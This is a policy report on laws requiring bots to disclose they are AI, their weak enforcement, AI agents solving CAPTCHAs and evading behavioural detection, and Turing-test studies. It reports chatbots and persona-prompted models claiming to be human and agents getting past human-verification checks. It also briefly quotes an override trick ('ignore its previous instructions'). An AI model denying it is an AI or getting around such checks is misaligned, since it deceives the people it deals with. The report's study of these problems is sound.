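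This division can put a single case before two regulators. Suppose the concierge firm publishes the food-poisoning claim without a label, using an agent from a company that makes its own models. The AI Office would check whether the company had marked the text, while a national authority would check whether the firm should have labelled it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate the division of responsibilities and that this may delay action. They also doubt that governments will pay for the technical expertise the work needs.

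Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 2 billion euros, the maximum is 60 million euros. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of 1 million euros risks at most 30,000 euros. That may not deter a small firm whose agents win more business by not disclosing that they are AI.

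Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, and the authorities can act without a complaint, which matters when people never learn they were misled. The AI Office can order a company to explain its system, keep records and let inspectors in, and impose daily penalties until the company complies. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a provider, the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

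The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies, including their names and any penalties. The Commission's pages on Article 50 mention no investigation or fine so far, but their purpose is to explain the duties, so they would not necessarily list one.

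## How bot-disclosure laws have been enforced

The EU's duty to inform is only months old, but California's bot-disclosure law, SB 1001, has been in force since 1 July 2019. Customers of the weight-loss company Noom sued under it, but a court dismissed that part of their lawsuit in 2021. Other claims in the same case led to a $62 million settlement. The law is hard to use partly because of what a prosecutor must prove.

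### What SB 1001 prohibits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) makes it illegal to use a bot online with the intent to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity. The law applies only if the operator does this to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote in an election. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable.

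Under SB 1001, a prosecutor has a good case against the operator of an agent that writes to pensioners through a website, posing as a retired nurse to sell them vitamins. The operator wants them to believe that a person is writing, the story about the nurse is false, and the purpose is a sale. If the agent only uses a human first name and everything it writes about the vitamins is true, the operator can reply that it deceived nobody about the content. If the agent gives bad medical advice but sells nothing, the law doesn't apply. It probably doesn't apply to a sales pitch by telephone either, since it defines a bot as an automated *online* account.

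An account also does not count as a bot if a person does a substantial part of the work. *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, a 2019 ABTL article by the lawyer Richard Schwartz, gives the example of a customer-service account that an employee takes over after a few automated exchanges. The woman whose agent reviews a restaurant would have a similar defence if the agent posted from an account that she mostly uses herself.

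Intent may be the hardest element to prove. A prosecutor might find an instruction telling the agent to deny being an AI. But a company that names its chatbot Emma without considering what customers will believe may not intend to mislead them, even if most think Emma is a person. Some deliberate deception is also legal. ABTL mentions an account that posted automated alerts about the California Highway Patrol. Its operator could have passed it off as a person's work because the alerts did not sell anything or sway an election.

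Much political activity also falls outside the law. According to *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*, from the Office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon, public relations firms have used software to flood government inboxes with thousands of emails at a time, some in the names of real residents. These emails are meant to sway officials rather than voters in an election, so SB 1001 does not seem to cover them. Cabaldon's bill to address such emails, SB 1159, passed a Senate committee unanimously in 2026.

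### Who was supposed to enforce it

An early draft of California's SB 1001 would have required large platforms to act on users' reports and to tell the state's Attorney General about suspected violators, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018). EFF opposed that draft. The legislature dropped these requirements, so the law makes nobody responsible for finding bots.

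The enacted text also does not specify a prosecutor or a fine. ABTL reports that the legislature expected the state's Department of Justice to spend only "tens of thousands of dollars" on investigations and prosecutions, which Schwartz took to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide *Do You Have to Disclose When Your Users Are Interacting* (2024) puts the Attorney General's maximum fine at $2,500 per violation. That power probably comes from California's general law against unfair competition rather than from SB 1001.

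In 2025 the California legislature considered a bill to widen SB 1001. The committee staff's analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), describes the gaps in SB 1001 over 15 pages but cites no prosecution under it. The staff were not surveying enforcement, however, and might not have mentioned a case that ended with a warning letter.

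A lack of prosecutions could also mean that companies obey the law. The staff wrote that disclosing that they are artificial is the industry standard for customer-service bots. However, many of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index were not documented as telling people by default that they are AI. SB 1001 may not require most of those agents to disclose anything, so a lack of disclosure would not show that anyone is breaking the law.

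### The claim against Noom

Noom sells a weight-loss programme by subscription. According to Perkins Coie, customers alleged that the company had promised them personal plans from human coaches, but that the coaches were bots. To cancel, according to Kelley Drye's *Noom to Pay Over $60M to Cancel Automatic Renewal Suit*, customers had to message their "coach", a bot that sent them instructions for cancelling through Apple's or Google's app store.

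SB 1001 does not state whether a private person can sue under it. ABTL predicted in 2019 that courts would not allow this, but suggested that consumers could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law for violations of SB 1001. Noom's customers did so. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that on 5 August 2021 the court dismissed the part of their unfair-competition claim based on SB 1001 but allowed several other claims to continue.

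Noom then agreed to pay $56 million in cash and $6 million in subscription credits. The settlement covered about 2 million accounts, so the cash came to roughly $28 per account before lawyers' fees. Under the proposed terms, Noom would explain automatic renewal more clearly and make customers agree to it separately, for example by ticking a box. The bot claim was no longer part of the case by the time of the settlement, and Kelley Drye presents the case as a dispute about renewals. Perkins Coie mentions the bot claim and the $56 million together, which could give the impression that Noom paid for hiding its bots.

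The dates fit that reading, because the settlement covers subscriptions bought between May 2016 and October 2020, and SB 1001 was in force for only the last 15 months of that period. Unless sales rose steeply towards the end, most customers in that period could not have relied on the bot law even if the court had accepted the claim.

### The bill that would have widened the law

Assemblymember Lori Wilson's AB 410 would have removed most of the obstacles in SB 1001. AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025) reproduces the amended text, which would have required anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure that it disclosed what it was in its first message, answered truthfully when asked, and never tried to mislead anyone about its identity. The purpose of the conversation would no longer have mattered. The bill covered generative AI accounts and applications that a reasonable person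 could mistake for human, so it would probably have applied to an agent phoning a restaurant.

AB 410's duty to answer truthfully would have applied even to a chatbot labeled as an AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) quotes tests by the magazine WIRED in which a Meta chatbot said it was a real private chef and not an AI, even though "AI by Meta" appeared under its picture. If Meta had been selling something, that label might have protected it under SB 1001. The chatbot's answer would have violated AB 410.

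An early version of the bill placed these duties on the bot. After Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, objected that its definitions might imply that bots were persons, Wilson moved the duties to the person who uses the bot. That could have made the woman in the evening-out example liable for her agent's unannounced call to the restaurant. EU law puts this duty on the provider, which can change the agent's behaviour for all its users at once.

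AB 410 would also have let the Attorney General, district attorneys, and city and county lawyers ask a court to order a violator to stop and pay a penalty of $1,000 per violation. If the court had counted each conversation as a violation, a company whose agent held 10,000 conversations without disclosing that it was a bot would have owed $10 million.

Microsoft supported the bill, as did the state's psychiatrists, who worried about undisclosed bots in online mental health support. Oakland Privacy wanted the law to stay focused on malicious bots. It mentioned that one of its members had built a harmless bot that posted a notice whenever a local council put surveillance technology on its agenda. EFF again raised constitutional objections.

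The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13–0. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills, then held it on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). LegiScan records no reason and no later action, so the bill appears to have lapsed when the session ended on 31 August 2026.

Cost may have played a part. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) estimates that a day in court costs about $10,500 and describes the total cost to the courts as unknown but potentially significant. But the Department of Justice expected no significant cost from this bill alone. As in 2018, the state does not seem to have planned for many prosecutions.

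### Newer laws without an intent test

Other laws depend on how the conversation appears to the customer, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove the operator's intent. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to believe it is human, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. In Maine, the company behind the Emma chatbot would be breaking the law even if it meant no harm and everything Emma wrote was true.

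Utah's 2024 law requires a consumer-facing bot to disclose that it is AI when someone asks, and in licensed occupations it must do so without being asked. Disclosing on request is easy, but it protects only people who already suspect they are talking to a bot. Dave Strauss, the London restaurant owner, got the kind of disclosure that Utah requires, but only because he asked.

California returned to the subject in September 2026 with AB 1609, a law on customer-service chatbots. The law applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). These businesses may not represent a chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. When a customer asks for a human, the business must also make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment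 within one business day.

The right to reach a human makes the notice more useful, because customers who learn that Emma is a chatbot can ask for a person instead, and many would. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. If customers act on that preference, a company that wants to save on staff has a reason not to disclose its chatbots.

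| Law | When the operator must disclose | Who can enforce it | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 (2018) | When hiding the bot serves to deceive someone about content, for a sale or an election vote | Not stated | Not stated |
| Utah (2024) | When a consumer asks, or from the start in licensed occupations | Attorney General and consumer protection agency | Up to $2,500 |
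| Colorado (2024, as signed) | When a consumer deals with an AI, unless this is obvious | Attorney General | Up to $20,000 |
| Maine (2025) | When a reasonable consumer may think the chatbot is human | As under the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act | As under the same act |
| California AB 410 (2025, not enacted) | Whenever a bot that could pass for human communicates autonomously | Public prosecutors | $1,000 |
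| California AB 1609 (2026) | When a large company's customer-service chatbot is likely to mislead a reasonable person | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 |

The laws that passed do little to help people who receive calls from agents. Maine, Utah and Colorado protect consumers who deal with a business's AI, and AB 1609 protects a business's customers. When the woman's agent phones a restaurant, the host is at work and is not a consumer. The agent therefore probably doesn't have to say it is an AI in any of the four states, although it would have to in Paris. Of the laws in the table, only AB 410 would have changed this.

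AB 1609 is too recent to have produced any cases. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, and California laws normally take effect the following January. Under the law, a company that misled 1,000 customers could owe almost $10 million if a court treated each conversation as a separate violation.

### Private lawsuits over companion chatbots

California regulates companion chatbots more strictly. SB 243, which Newsom signed in 2025, covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. According to the law firm O'Melveny, it excludes chatbots used only for customer service. Operators must tell users that the companion is not human if a reasonable user would be misled into thinking it is. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* adds that minors must get a reminder every three hours and that users can sue.

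SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, strengthens these rules for children. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) describe it in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* as the only American law that requires companion chatbot operators both to assess risks to children and to submit to independent child safety audits. The law also adds age checks and default limits on how long a child can chat.

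A child who suffers "an actual harm" can sue under SB 1119, and so can a parent on the child's behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that none of the other bills in its review of the session created a similar right. Private lawsuits let families act when a busy prosecutor does not. But a missing notice alone is not grounds for a lawsuit under SB 1119. If an AI companion encourages a teenager to hurt himself, his parents can sue even if he always knew that it was an AI. Such cases would test whether companions are safe, but many would reveal little about whether disclosure works.

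### Cases under older laws

Lawyers can often sue over deceptive bots without a bot-disclosure law. ABTL argues that facts amounting to a violation of SB 1001 would probably also amount to fraud or negligent misrepresentation. A customer suing on those grounds would also have to prove that she was justified in relying on the lie. A pensioner who bought vitamins because a bot posing as a retired nurse from her town recommended them could probably prove this. A voter would find it harder, since she would have to show that a bot's message changed what she did and that she suffered a loss the law recognises. A bot-disclosure law could therefore be most useful in elections, although constitutional objections are also strongest there.

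The Federal Trade Commission may treat some undisclosed bots as an unfair or deceptive practice. Perkins Coie considers the risk greatest when a bot introduces itself with a human name, when customers are paying for human contact, as on a dating app, or when a game promises matches between real players. In those cases, hiding the bot deceives customers because they are not getting what they paid for. Noom's alleged promise of human coaches was similar.

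In January 2024, people in New Hampshire received robocalls in which a synthetic imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's Democratic primary. Political consultants had allegedly made the voice with an AI tool. In February, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, covers AI-generated voices in robocalls, which gave state attorneys general a way to pursue the callers. A law worded like SB 1001 would probably not have covered these calls because they did not come from an online account.

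California has an even older rule for automatic dialling machines. Before the machine plays its message, a live human must introduce the call, ask whether the person agrees to hear the recording, and say so if the recording uses an artificial voice. If the rule applied to AI agents, a human would have to open every call, leaving little reason to use an agent. But the rule was written for prerecorded messages, so it may not cover an agent that composes its replies during the conversation.

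Few of these disputes are only about concealing a machine. Noom's settlement was mainly about renewals. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its customer-service bot had wrongly offered, but the passenger would have been just as misinformed if he had known he was reading a bot's answer. The Biden calls come closest, because anyone who knew the voice was synthetic would have known that the president was not speaking. But the callers also impersonated a particular man and tried to keep people from voting, which would also have been wrong if they had used a human impressionist.

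### Whom the laws reach

Noom was easy to sue because it had a name, an address and about 2 million paying accounts. During the case it handed over more than 106,000 documents, and the customers' experts analysed over 2 billion records. Air Canada was equally easy to find. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts from abroad may leave no name or company to sue, and a $1,000 penalty would then have little effect because nobody could collect it.

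The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that bad actors probably would not disclose their bots, but its staff hoped that notices from honest companies would at least teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. That might help elderly people who don't know a machine can copy a voice, unless they start trusting every caller who gives no notice.

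Platforms deal with far more fake accounts than any prosecutor could. According to the committee's staff, Meta acted against 1.4 billion accounts in the last three months of 2024. A platform can close an account without knowing who runs it or what that person intended. But it follows its own rules, makes mistakes, and may have little reason to act against AI characters it created.

To show that disclosure laws add something, a prosecutor would have to win a case that would fail under ordinary deception law. For example, a company in Maine might sell good vitamins through a chatbot that poses as a human but describes the products accurately. The company would be breaking the disclosure law, but a fraud claim would probably fail because no customer lost money. Winning a case over a bot that misled voters would also show this, since voters can rarely prove a loss.

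A law can work without any court cases, however, if it leads companies to disclose. This effect should be unusually easy to test for AB 1609, because the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million. Researchers could open chats with a few hundred companies on either side of that threshold, before and after the law takes effect, and record how many disclose that the customer is talking to an AI. If disclosure rose among companies just above the threshold but not among those just below it, the law would be the most likely reason.

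## Whether websites can still tell agents from people

A website that can't rely on operators to disclose their agents has to detect the agents itself. Many sites have used CAPTCHAs for this for about twenty years, but software can now solve most of the common types. Sites can also look at how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse, but it's unclear how well this would work on unfamiliar agents or how many people it would wrongly flag.

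### From distorted letters to hidden scores

To pass the earliest CAPTCHAs, visitors had to type out distorted text shown in an image. By 2014, automated tools could read such text with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Many sites switched to pictures. In Google's reCAPTCHA v2, for example, visitors have to select every square in a grid that contains part of a motorcycle.

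Software then learned to recognise the pictures. Earlier studies had solved 68–71% of reCAPTCHA v2's image tests, and Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, solved 100% with publicly available image-recognition software. Their program still often had to solve several puzzles in a row to get in, and in one experiment reCAPTCHA kept presenting new ones until the researchers gave up after about 200. Recognising the pictures was no longer enough because reCAPTCHA also assessed the visitor in other ways. The researchers found evidence that it relies heavily on cookies and browsing history.

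Many visitors now see only a box labelled "I'm not a robot". If their browsing history and mouse movements look human enough, they get in without a puzzle. A newer version, reCAPTCHA v3, has no puzzle and gives the site a risk score based on how the visitor behaves there. When Google introduced it, years before the 2024 result, software could already solve most of the image tests. But someone whose browser has little history may get a bad score, and sites often then show them the image puzzles that software can solve.

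Operators can also get past a CAPTCHA without any AI. Searles and colleagues describe "CAPTCHA farms", sweatshop-like businesses that pay people to solve the puzzles for bots. The site gets a correct answer from a real person, but not from the one using the site. Personhood credentials have the same weakness when their owners lend them to agents.

### How people compare with software

Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs, and compared the results with the fastest automated attacks they could find in earlier papers.

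| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Software: seconds | Software: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCAPTCHA images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | Not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison is rough, because the software figures come from separate experiments, some on older versions of the tests. For distorted text, the human figure measures how often participants agreed with each other. But people failed the reCAPTCHA images almost one time in five, so Google could not make them much harder without shutting out more people.

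CAPTCHAs also burden some people more than others. Solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 people quit before finishing, even though they were being paid. Education made no difference to solving time in the main study, but *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 reCAPTCHA v2 users, found that it did.

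CAPTCHAs also protect research from bots. The 1,400-person study recruited participants online, and the researchers were reasonably confident that these participants were not bots, partly because each had solved ten modern CAPTCHAs. That was a fair argument in 2023 but would be much weaker for an online survey today.

### What general-purpose agents can solve

The program that solved reCAPTCHA's images in 2024 could do nothing else. A general-purpose agent has to find the puzzle on a page, understand the instructions and operate the controls, and in 2025 agents were still bad at this. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced 225 puzzles of 20 types, including sliders, jigsaws and icons to click in a given order. People solved 93.3%. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%, and no other agent solved more than 25%.

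Each agent tried each type of puzzle only once, so 40% is about 8 puzzles out of 20, and a five-point gap between two agents may be a single puzzle. Luo and colleagues left out distorted text and simple image classification because basic software could already solve them. Their result shows that some puzzles were still hard for agents, but it doesn't show that the CAPTCHAs on most websites were hard for them.

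Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models on the real reCAPTCHA v2, using Google's demonstration page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. GPT-5 did worst mainly because it deliberated for so long, clicking and unclicking the same squares, that the puzzles timed out. All three models almost always failed when an object spread across several squares. There were only 75 trials, and the agents could make several attempts in each. Roundtable also sells systems for proving that users are human, so it benefits if people think CAPTCHAs are failing.

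The strongest recent results come from *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on ten types of simulated CAPTCHA. It also tested them with cluttered pages, harder puzzles, and a stricter check of the agent's clicks and drags as well as its answer. The table gives success rates for five of the models.

| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Answer and actions checked |
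|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4% | 8.6% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The last two columns cover only five and eight types of puzzle, but the smaller selection doesn't explain the fall in the last column, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.0% on the same eight types when only the answer counted. On slider puzzles, it put the piece in the right place 98% of the time, but only 10% of its attempts passed when the test also checked how it had dragged the piece.

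A site could therefore stop many of these agents by checking how they solve a puzzle. But Song and colleagues give no human scores in their main results, so those results don't show how many real visitors such checks would turn away. The checks are simulations, and commercial systems may be stricter or more lenient. The models tested are also several months old. Google's developer guide *Computer use* now covers Gemini 4 models that can operate a browser, and they may well do better.

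The best score rose from 40% in 2025 to 90% in 2026, but the two tests used different puzzles, so comparing them doesn't measure the rate of progress. The scores still suggest that a correct answer is now poor evidence that the visitor is human.

### Agents that could pass but are told to stop

In July 2025 a Reddit user posted screenshots of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ticking an "I am not a robot" box and carrying on with its task. The agent passed a Cloudflare check that decides whether a visitor should get an image puzzle. It did not face a puzzle itself, as Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Agent casually clicks through “I am not a robot” verification* (2025) points out.

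The evidence that ChatGPT agent can bypass CAPTCHAs is thin. OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that nobody had independently verified the screenshots, and it lists an article reporting that attempts to reproduce the result had failed. Even if the agent did pass, Cloudflare may have known what it was and let it in. A week later, Willison (2025) described in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent* how the agent identifies itself in its web requests, and Cloudflare's *The age of agents* names it among the first agents that the company recognises by their signatures.

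In a similar case, Willison withdrew his claim that Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model had solved one of Google's own CAPTCHAs in a demonstration. The service hosting the demonstration had apparently solved it.

An agent may stop at a CAPTCHA because of its maker's policy. OpenAI wrote that the model behind its earlier agent, Operator, asks the user to confirm before it responds to a CAPTCHA. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* lists bypassing CAPTCHAs among the risky actions that developers can prevent the model from completing on its own. In Google's current system, a safety check can allow an action, require the user's confirmation or block it. But the developer's software carries out the action, so the developer has to enforce the decision.

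The low benchmark scores mostly reflect inability rather than refusal, since the researchers wanted the agents to solve the puzzles. Some agents misread the image, and others recognised the right object but clicked in the wrong place. Better models can overcome these problems. A policy of refusing to solve CAPTCHAs can last longer, but only at companies that choose to keep it, and many of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had no clear public policy on CAPTCHAs.

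Even if agents always leave the "I'm not a robot" box to their users, a website's operator may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent is using the site. Suppose an agent buying a concert ticket asks its user to tick the box. She does, and the agent then chooses the seats and pays. The tick correctly shows that a person was present, but the agent did nearly everything else.

### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

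A site can avoid this problem by monitoring the whole visit. Wang and colleagues compared seven browsing agents with 56 students and trained a program to identify which agent, if any, was using their site. Using behaviour alone, the program scored 0.9994 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of cases the program finds with how often its labels are right.

Typing was one of the best clues. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, left an average of 1.4 milliseconds between releasing one key and pressing the next, far less than any student. The students typed more slowly and much less regularly, and they often pressed a key before releasing the last one. All seven agents were also detectable because their pointers jumped straight to wherever they clicked.

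Browser traits, such as fonts and screen size, were less useful, scoring only 0.82, because some agents shared them. But they sometimes exposed an inconsistency. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, sometimes reported running on a Mac while using the Windows shortcut for pasting text.

The program did much worse on unfamiliar tasks when it used behaviour alone. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits brought the score back above 0.93. Mistaking one agent for another lowers these scores, so they don't show how many agents would pass as people. The program was also trained on only seven agents, and a new one might match none of them.

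Speed matters as well, because site operators would like to spot an agent before it buys anything. The program came close to its best performance after about a minute when it used both kinds of evidence, and after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. An agent that buys a ticket in thirty seconds could leave the site before the program reaches that level in either case.

Behavioural tells may also vary between studies. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports that most agents relied on the keyboard more than the mouse, but that the open-source agent Skyvern moved and typed in a humanlike way. A month earlier, Wang and colleagues had found Skyvern easy to recognise. The two studies used different tasks and measurements, so their findings may not conflict, but a detector built on one study might not work in the conditions of the other.

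Cloudflare's free product caught only one of the seven agents, though its paid services may do better. That agent, Manus, was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because Manus had identified itself. If so, the free product caught none of the agents by their behaviour.

### How many people a good detector would flag

A detector that is right about 99% of visitors can still wrongly flag many people. Suppose a site has 1,000,000 sessions, 5% of them by agents. If the detector catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people, it will mistake 9,500 human sessions for agents.

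| | Sessions | Flagged as agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50,000 | 49,500 |
| People | 950,000 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 59,000 |

About one flagged session in six therefore belongs to a person. In general,

*share of flagged sessions that are people = e(1 − a) / [e(1 − a) + ca]*

where *a* is the share of sessions that are agents, *c* is the share of agents the detector catches, and *e* is the share of people it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on *a*, which most sites don't know. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare estimate that AI bots made up 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025, but that includes crawlers that collect pages for search engines and AI training, so the share for browsing agents must be lower.

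A successful disclosure law would make the remaining flags less reliable. Suppose 40,000 of the 50,000 agents sign their requests, so the site can identify them without the detector. The detector would then catch 9,900 of the 10,000 unsigned agents, but it would still flag 9,500 people. Almost half of the flagged sessions would belong to people, even though the detector's error rates had not changed.

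The 1% error rate is also hard to verify. Wang and colleagues had 546 human sessions and set aside a fifth of their data for testing, so the test set had about 109 human sessions. Even if their program classified all of them correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, the site in the example would wrongly flag about 25,600 people, and one in three flagged sessions would be human. The true error rate could be higher still, because all the participants were undergraduates, and older or disabled people may use a website differently.

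The harm from a false positive depends on what the site does next. If it blocks everyone it flags, 9,500 people in the original example lose access. If it gives them an image puzzle instead, and they do as well as the people in the 2023 study, about 1,800 will fail the first puzzle. An agent that did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on Song and colleagues' clean pages would pass nine times out of ten. The puzzles were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a CAPTCHA could now turn away a larger share of the people than of the agents.

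A gentler response, such as limiting how many tickets a flagged visitor can buy, would do less harm and still make it harder for one operator to buy hundreds.

### Accidental tells and required signals

CAPTCHAs failed because they tested abilities that AI developers were improving anyway. A company that trains its model to read street signs or operate a spreadsheet will also make it better at solving CAPTCHA image grids and sliders.

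Typing and mouse movement are a little different. An agent works faster by pasting text, so its maker has no reason to make it type like a person unless sites start to block agents that paste. Widespread behavioural detection would create that reason, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race. They also found that a tell can change easily. When they told all the agents in one task to type instead of pasting, Claude did, but it left less than a thousandth of a second between keys, which gave it away just as clearly.

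This history shows that accidental differences between agents and people are a poor basis for a law, because nobody has a duty to preserve them. It is much less relevant to signals that a law would require, such as signed web requests, because those do not disappear as models improve.

Lawmakers could turn an accidental tell into a required one, for example by forbidding companies from making their agents imitate human mouse movements. Such a rule would cost companies little and could keep their agents recognisable for years. But anyone can change the code of open-source agents such as Skyvern and Browser Use, and sites would still have to rely on accidental tells to detect operators who ignored the rule.

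## Whether people can tell, and whether agents admit it when asked

A website can record how its visitors type, but a restaurant host answering the phone has only her own judgement. She can listen for something odd or ask the caller whether it is an AI. Experiments on people suggest that listening often fails. Experiments on AI models suggest that asking works well with some models and badly with others, and that a one-sentence instruction from the operator is usually enough to stop a model from answering honestly.

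### Typed conversations

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen analysed 1,023 games of a three-party version of Turing's imitation game. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with two witnesses at once, a person and an AI, and after five minutes chose which was the person. A typical game had only eight messages. The participants were 126 students and 158 online workers.

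Each language model received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told it to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background information such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| AI witness | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
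| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 with its persona as the AI less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. They usually recognized ELIZA, the 1960s psychotherapist program, as a machine, so they weren't simply guessing.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, from 36% to 73%. Jones and Bergen had picked it after trying five prompts and seven models, so the higher figure reflects what an operator can achieve with deliberate effort. An assistant whose maker isn't trying to fool anyone should be easier to spot, since GPT-4.5 had instructions to pass as human even without the persona.

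*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an earlier test in which each interrogator talked to a single witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human only 67% of the time, so they mistook real people for machines about a third of the time. If a law relied on the public to report undisclosed agents, many reports could be about people.

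A small, more recent test points the same way. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested a language model in Finnish, which might have been harder to imitate. The final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, the true share of correct verdicts could plausibly lie anywhere from about a third to just under two-thirds.

More text may not help much either. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to pick out the human conversation from AI-generated group discussions, and found no significant link between a discussion's length and their success.

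### The cues people rely on

Interrogators in the three-party test made small talk in 61% of games. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective strategies. They did best when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or tried a known trick such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. A host taking bookings can't practically use these strategies on every caller.

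Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing style, such as a typo or a casual phrase, but a persona prompt can make an AI produce both. Interrogators were more accurate when they looked at how directly a witness handled questions, or noticed that a witness didn't know something any AI would know. Ignorance is also easy to fake, so that cue may not stay reliable.

Practice might help a little. Jones and Bergen (2023) found in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting AI. But in the 2025 experiment, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy, which weakens the case for relying on public education instead of disclosure.

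AI judges do somewhat better. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave models pairs of dialogues and asked which one was between two humans. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose correctly only 78% of the time, even though it knew that exactly one dialogue in each pair qualified.

### Synthetic voices

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues that used AI clones of real people's voices. Listeners thought that a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. When they had to say whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time.

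People may find it even harder to tell AI voices from human ones in scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and their average accuracy was below chance. They often mistook human recordings for AI. They listened for hesitations, pauses and changes of tone, which speech systems increasingly reproduce, as Duplex did in 2018.

Holding a whole conversation is harder for a machine. *Human or Machine?* (February 2026) collected 2,968 judgements of dialogues between 28 people and nine systems that take in speech and reply in speech. None of the systems passed as human. They understood people well enough, but their vocal delivery, emotional expression and personality gave them away. Newer systems may do better.

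Listeners can also hear a difference when they compare voices directly. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) had actors improvise 120 turns as customer-service staff and paired their speech with synthetic versions. Listeners judged the synthetic voice more human in only 19% of trials. A host hears one caller at a time, so she will probably do worse than these listeners.

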